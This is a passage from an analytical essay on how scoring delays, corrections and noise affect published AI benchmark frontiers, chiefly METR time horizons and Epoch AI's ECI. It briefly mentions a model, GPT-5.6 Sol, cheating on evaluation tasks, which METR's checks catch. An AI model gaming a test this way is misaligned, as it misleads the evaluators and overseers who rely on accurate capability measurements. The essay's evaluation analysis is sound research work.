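The corrected figure still depends on METR's choice of method. Most of the other reasonable methods METR tried lowered recent models' 50% time horizons further. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on those tasks, and Anthropic said it hadn't.

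In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Oddly, this lowered its 50% time horizon from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on easy tasks had been making the curve shallower and pushing the estimate up.

Which tasks METR counts also affects how accurate the February forecast appears. Its prediction of 8.7 hours for Opus was 27% too low by METR's main method, but it would have been 21% too high if METR had used only private tasks.

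Other evaluators revise their scores too. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. An early FrontierMath score was therefore a better guide to a model's rank than to how many of the problems it could solve.

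Arena warns readers that some of its scores may change. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes.

### Publishing early or waiting

The main argument for publishing early is that readers will otherwise rely on something worse. METR's first figure was 21% above its corrected one for Opus 4.6 and 12% above for Codex. The forum guesses were off by 27% and 42%, respectively. The comparison is somewhat biased toward METR because its first and corrected figures came from the same test runs, but a reader on 20 February was still better off with METR's number.

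The most important finding also held after the correction. Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 2.2 times GPT-5.2's on the first figures and 2.0 times on the corrected ones, and Codex was about level with GPT-5.2 on both. An error that affects similar models in similar ways distorts comparisons between them much less than it distorts their individual scores.

Early publication also lets other people look for problems. METR makes its analysis code and data available, so outsiders can try different methods themselves.

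The argument for waiting to publish is that people start using a number as soon as it appears. On the day METR published its first figures, akimakimov treated them as evidence that growth in time horizons was accelerating. A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original, and frequent corrections could make readers trust an evaluator less. METR's checks for cheating and broken tasks can also prevent mistakes far larger than the one in March, such as counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success.

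An evaluator deciding whether to delay a score should compare the likely size of a correction with the difference readers care about. A 20% correction could not have erased Opus 4.6's twofold lead, so METR was right not to hold the score back for further analysis. The case for rushing out a score is much weaker when it would only show that one model is slightly ahead of another. METR (2026) considers it of little importance whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

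No single number for Sol would have been safe to publish, but readers learned more from METR's three conflicting estimates than they would have from no estimate at all. An evaluator with a similar problem could also publish its conflicting estimates within days, as long as it kept them off the main chart.

Early scores need clear records of later changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what changed in a test when they revise a result. Raschka, who republishes Artificial Analysis scores, records the date of each copy because the firm revises both its tests and models' results.

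METR mentioned the mistake in its log entry for 3 March but gave no figures there. It later charted the old and new estimates in a separate post. Listing both values in the log would help someone who remembers 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 see why the page now shows 12 hours.

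## What the delay does to measured progress

Reporting lags make the best published score lower than it would be if new models were scored immediately. With METR's typical lag of about two weeks, the best published time horizon is roughly 10% below the trend, which is well within METR's margin of error. After six months without a new score, the best published time horizon is less than a third of the trend. A steady lag doesn't change how fast progress appears to be, but testing a different mix of models can. Lags also delay when outsiders could notice a real acceleration.

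### The published frontier

For one test suite, define two quantities at date t:

- P(t), the published frontier, is the highest score that the evaluator has published by t.
- R(t), the released frontier, is the highest score among all models released by t, including those whose scores come later.

If the evaluator never publishes a score before release, every model that counts toward P(t) also counts toward R(t), so

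P(t) ≤ R(t).

The two are equal once the evaluator has scored the best released model, even if weaker models are still waiting.

The top published score sometimes belongs to a model that isn't generally available, as when Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first during its restricted launch. An early score can also be too high, as METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was before the correction in March.

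Suppose time horizons double every D months, so that the trend is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D),

where H₀ is the time horizon at the start. If the best scored model came out A months ago and was exactly on the trend that day, the published frontier is H(t − A). The chart therefore understates the trend by a factor of

H(t) / P(t) = 2^(A/D).

Kinniment and colleagues put D at about 3.6 months in November 2026. METR's earlier figures, given in its January update (METR, 2026), were 129 days (about 4.2 months) and, for 2019 to 2025, about 7 months.

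| Doubling time D | A = 0.5 months | A = 1.5 months | A = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 4.2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The same delay leaves more progress unmeasured when progress is faster. Six months without a score covers less than one doubling at the old rate, but one and two-thirds doublings at the new rate.

The formula assumes steady growth, a best scored model that was on the trend at release, and a suite that can measure both old and new models. It also compares the chart with a smooth trend, although new models raise the record in steps. If a record-setting model comes out every G months and always gets its score L months later, A rises from L to L + G and then drops back, so it averages L + G/2. The G/2 would remain even if the evaluator scored models instantly. Only L is the evaluator's delay, and on average it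 lowers the chart by a factor of 2^(L/D).

These assumptions are hardest to defend over long gaps. By 20 November 2026, after METR's break in scoring, Opus 4.6 was 9.5 months old. Multiplying its 12-hour score by 2^(9.5/3.6) gives about 74 hours, but Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The November tasks are new and harder, so the difference could come from the tasks rather than from slower progress. Either way, the formula is not a reliable way to fill in a missing score.

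Fithian found that multiplying the length of a task by a given factor also does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a model could double its time horizon in that range with little real improvement. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. The factors in the table are therefore more meaningful now that time horizons are hours long.

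### METR's chart on 15 February 2026

METR's chart plots each model at its release date, even if its score arrived weeks later, so readers can't see afterward that the model was missing. The log makes it possible to rebuild the chart as it stood on a given day. This table does so for 15 February 2026, using METR's later corrected time horizons throughout so that the only difference is the missing models.

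| Model | Public release | Added to the log | Time horizon | On the chart on 15 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 3.7 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 4.9 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 5.9 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 12.0 hours | No |
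| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 5.8 hours | No |

A reader that day saw a best time horizon of 5.9 hours and no models released after 11 December. A model with twice that time horizon had already been out for ten days, but the reader could easily have mistaken the lack of newer entries for a pause in progress.

GPT-5.2 was 66 days old, so the formula gives a factor of 1.5. The real factor was 2.0, because Opus 4.6 was well above the trend. On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 led the chart at 51 days old, the formula would have given 1.4, which was too high. The best model released by then that METR later scored was GPT-5.2, and its score was only 1.2 times as high as Opus 4.5's.

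When Cotra made her forecast for the end of 2026 in January, she started from Opus 4.5's score of roughly five hours. GPT-5.2 had been out for 34 days but had no score yet. Starting from its later score of 5.9 hours would have raised her median from 24 hours to about 29, still well inside her 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The missing score therefore explains little of why the forecast soon looked too low. Opus 4.6 had not yet been released, so no evaluator could have scored it in time.

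The same method can be applied to a longer period, from 1 January to 4 March, the day before GPT-5.4 came out. The chart was too low by a factor of 1.2 on 34 of those days and by a factor of 2.0 on 15. On the other 14 days it matched the best released model that METR ever scored. The geometric mean of these factors over all 63 days, counting the 14 matching days as 1, is about 1.3.

Gemini 3 Pro took the longest of the five to be scored, at 77 days, but the delay barely affected the top of the chart because the stronger Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini. Delays in scoring record-holders are the ones that matter for the frontier, so an evaluator with limited staff can best keep its chart current by testing likely record-holders first.

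METR could warn readers simply by shading the most recent 45 days of the chart, since about three quarters of the models in its log had a score within that time. It could also draw a second line showing the best score published by each date.

### When delay changes the slope

If the delay is the same for every model, plotting scores by the date they were published shifts the trend later without changing its slope. Plotting them by the model's release date leaves the trend in place, missing only the newest models.

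A changing lag does alter the slope of a chart plotted by publication date. Let L(t) be the lag of the models whose scores come out at date t. On a log scale, the published frontier then grows by

(1 − L′(t)) / D

doublings a month, where L′(t) is how fast the lag is growing, in months per month. METR's median lag rose from 6 days for models released in 2025 to 36 days for those released in early 2026. If that extra month built up over eight months, L′ is about 1/8, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.1. When an evaluator clears a backlog, L′ is negative and progress seems to speed up. Plotting by release date avoids both illusions.

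A change in which models the evaluator tests can still distort measured progress. Suppose companies release models in groups of three, one on the trend, one with half that time horizon and one with a quarter of it. An evaluator that scores all three gets a geometric average one doubling below the trend. A year later it has less time and tests only the strongest model in each group. The trend has risen by 3.3 doublings, but the average of the scored models has risen by 4.3. A line fitted to all the points would give a doubling time of 2.8 months instead of 3.6, even though the models were still improving at the same rate.

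The bias is different for a line drawn only through record-holders. Skipping a model doesn't affect that line unless the model would have set a record, in which case the line is too low until the evaluator scores a better one. Testing only likely record-holders can therefore make the average model look too strong, but it can't make the frontier look too strong unless the scores themselves are wrong.

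METR's January 2026 suite carries some risk of the first kind because METR re-estimated mostly leading models. METR also re-estimated no models from before 2023, so it had to join old estimates for those models to new estimates for later ones to compare growth over the whole period. It also warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Later in 2026, the selection had the opposite effect. METR left out the strongest models, which its suite could no longer measure reliably. Those models were the most likely to show fast progress, so a trend line through the rest would probably have understated the rate of progress.

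### How soon outsiders could notice an acceleration

Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research, so it would be useful to know how quickly benchmark scores could reveal this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested the statistical method behind the ECI on artificial data and concluded that it could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

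Their simulation works as follows:

1. Create, for example, 600 models spread evenly over the years 2020 to 2030, with capability rising steadily until 2027 and twice as fast afterward, plus some random noise.
2. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the original rate.
3. Give each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, discarding scores that are close to 0% or 100%.
4. Estimate the models' capabilities from the scores alone.
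5. Fit a line with one bend to the frontier models, and report an acceleration if the slope after the bend is sufficiently steeper than before.

The simulation has no reporting lag, so all of a model's scores are available on its release date. It includes 600 models over ten years, so about 10 to 15 arrive in the two or three months before detection.

Noise had the largest effect on how long detection took. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When all models sped up, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter did.

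#### Adding realistic lags

Suppose that r models a day come out after the speed-up begins, and that detection requires a certain number of them to have scores. After T days, the expected number with scores is

N(T) = r × (T − ℓ),

where ℓ is the mean lag, counting any lag longer than T as T. Without lags the number would be rT. Detection therefore takes about ℓ days longer.

METR's lags are a realistic example. Their mean is about 25 days, calculated as the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve from METR's log. Adding this to two to three months gives about 85 to 115 days. With the slower scoring of early 2026, the mean is about 37 days and the range is 97 to 127 days. These figures are approximate because the simulation gives each model several scores, while METR gives it one. They also assume that every model eventually gets a score.

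An extra 25 days of delay matters more when progress is accelerating. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, time horizons would grow about threefold in the 90 days before an alarm if there were no lags, and more than fourfold in the 115 days before an alarm with lags.

#### False alarms

An alarm would also be hard to trust. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose the chance of a real acceleration is 20% and the method never misses one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

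0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 40%.

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method, together with other evidence, to flag cases for further investigation. "Early warning" seems to overstate what the method can do at that error rate. Waiting for more scores would presumably reduce the false alarms, but it would also delay detection.

On real data, the method placed a bend in spring 2024, when progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. This 1.95-fold speed-up was just short of the preset twofold threshold, so a strict rule would not have raised an alarm.

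In a separate check, they drew a straight line through the data available up to the start of September 2024, about five months after the estimated bend. The line still slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately picked an unfavourable date, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. But a real acceleration could easily begin with a new kind of model, which is when older data are least useful.

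This research also had a short lag. Ho and colleagues published on 2 December 2025 with data up to 17 November, so their analysis did not include Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the next day, or Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a week after that.

### A combined index with few scores

The ECI can include a new model sooner than a single slow suite can, but only once the model has four scores. Suppose a model will eventually have scores on eight of Epoch AI's benchmarks, and each score has the same independent chance of being available by a given day. If that chance is 25%, the model has an 11% probability of having at least four scores by then. If it is 50%, the probability is 64%. A model can therefore go without an ECI for some time after its first results appear.

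The average model in Ho and colleagues' data had 7.4 scores, close to the 7.5 that the simulation assigns before discarding extreme ones. But the real scores had accumulated over months or years. The forecaster who tried to predict METR's results in February 2026 found only three or four scores for each new model.

With so few scores, it matters a great deal which benchmarks they come from. *a benchmark is a sensor* measures how precisely a single benchmark result determines a model's ECI. The answer depends on the benchmark's noise, its difficulty and how steeply scores rise with capability. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, an error of e in a score s becomes an error of about

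e / (a × s × (1 − s))

in capability, where a is the benchmark's steepness. The same error therefore has about five times as much effect at a score of 95% as at 50%. A strong new model may get its first results on older tests that it nearly saturates, and those reveal little about how strong it is.

Some errors have a predictable direction. Epoch AI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and hosting companies. Further tests can raise that score but never lower it, so a model tested only once tends to start too low. New benchmarks can make a model start too high. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. The first model to do well is then rated too highly until others succeed and the estimated difficulty falls.

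Ho and colleagues found similar results overall when they changed the minimum number of benchmarks per model, but a lower minimum produced more outliers, with estimated capabilities much higher or lower than expected. Requiring four scores therefore delays estimates but makes misleading ones less common. Epoch AI could publish provisional estimates earlier, with wide error ranges, if it kept them out of its trend calculations.

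### Has progress accelerated?

In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well each curve predicted later data, mainly from the following six months.

Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise rate.

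The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning suite WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

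Epoch tested four ways of preparing the data, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One included only models that beat all previous releases, and another included the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best available score on each day, with or without smoothing between releases. The last option prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

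All four use release dates, so the predictions draw on some scores that a forecaster wouldn't have had at the time. For example, a forecast using models released by 15 February 2026 would include Opus 4.6's time horizon, which METR published five days later. There are few of these extra points, but they are at the end of the line, where they influence a forecast most. Rerunning the study with publication dates would show how much this matters. It probably wouldn't overturn the finding, since lags of a few weeks are short compared with several years of data.

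The evidence took much longer to build up than the lags alone would suggest. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, 19 months before the study. Scores arrived soon enough for METR to notice a possible acceleration about six months later, in its original time-horizon paper of March 2025, but comparing explanations for it took much more data.

### Noise compared with delay

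The case for worrying less about lag is that the scores themselves are so uncertain. The formula makes the two comparable, because an error by a factor of f is as large as a delay of

D × log₂ f

months. METR reports that its error ranges have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. At the current doubling time, a factor of two equals 3.6 months of delay.

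METR's figures for how long people take to complete tasks are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times, which made the error ranges for time horizons 14% wider. If all of METR's human times were too high, or all were too low, by as much as one person typically differs from another, time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

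| Source of error | Factor | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| A lag of two weeks | 1.1 | 0.5 months |
| METR's usual error range, each way | 2 | 3.6 months |
| Lower end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 months |
| Upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.9 months |
| Systematic error in human times, from ErnestScribbler | 2.3 | 4.3 months |

For a single model, METR's usual lag matters much less than the uncertainty in the model's score. Its effect even falls within the 10% to 20% difference that METR considers too small to care about. A lag starts to matter more than the uncertainty at roughly four months, and the effect of a six-month lag exceeds most of the errors in the table.

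Noise also tends to raise the record score, which offsets some of the effect of delay. Suppose three models are equally good, and each score has an independent error that stays within a factor of two 95% of the time. The highest of the three scores will typically be about 1.35 times too high, enough to cancel 1.5 months of delay. METR's errors are partly shared between models because it tests them on the same tasks, so the actual effect should be smaller.

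Noise affects the trend less. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Many models contribute to the slope, and an error that affects all of them equally leaves it unchanged. A 10% change in D also makes little difference to the understatement factor, which for a six-month gap would be between about 2.9 and 3.6 instead of 3.2. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. This possible bias is untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

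A more fundamental objection is that time horizons are a poor measure of real work, however promptly METR publishes them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is equivalent to 18 months of progress. This gap makes AI look more capable, whereas a reporting lag makes it look less capable.

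Naam's ratios are less reliable than METR's error ranges. Their benchmark side uses time horizons estimated from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and the companies' internal tasks differ from METR's. But METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones. For judging what AI can do in an office, better tasks would help more than getting scores two weeks sooner.

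### Models that outsiders can't score

Even a leaderboard with no reporting lag would trail the strongest models inside AI companies. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before it released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public. If companies' best internal models are typically 105 days ahead of their public ones, the formula gives a factor of about 1.9. METR's typical two-week lag would raise it only to about 2.1. These figures are rough because the two Anthropic models were different.

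The effect of internal models on the measured rate of progress is less clear. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence of the cause.

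Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that outsiders could not have seen the acceleration clearly. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) Someone with data only on public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation became untenable once internal models filled in the points between. The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

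The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. METR's broader estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The internal models seem more useful for showing whether progress was sudden or steady. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
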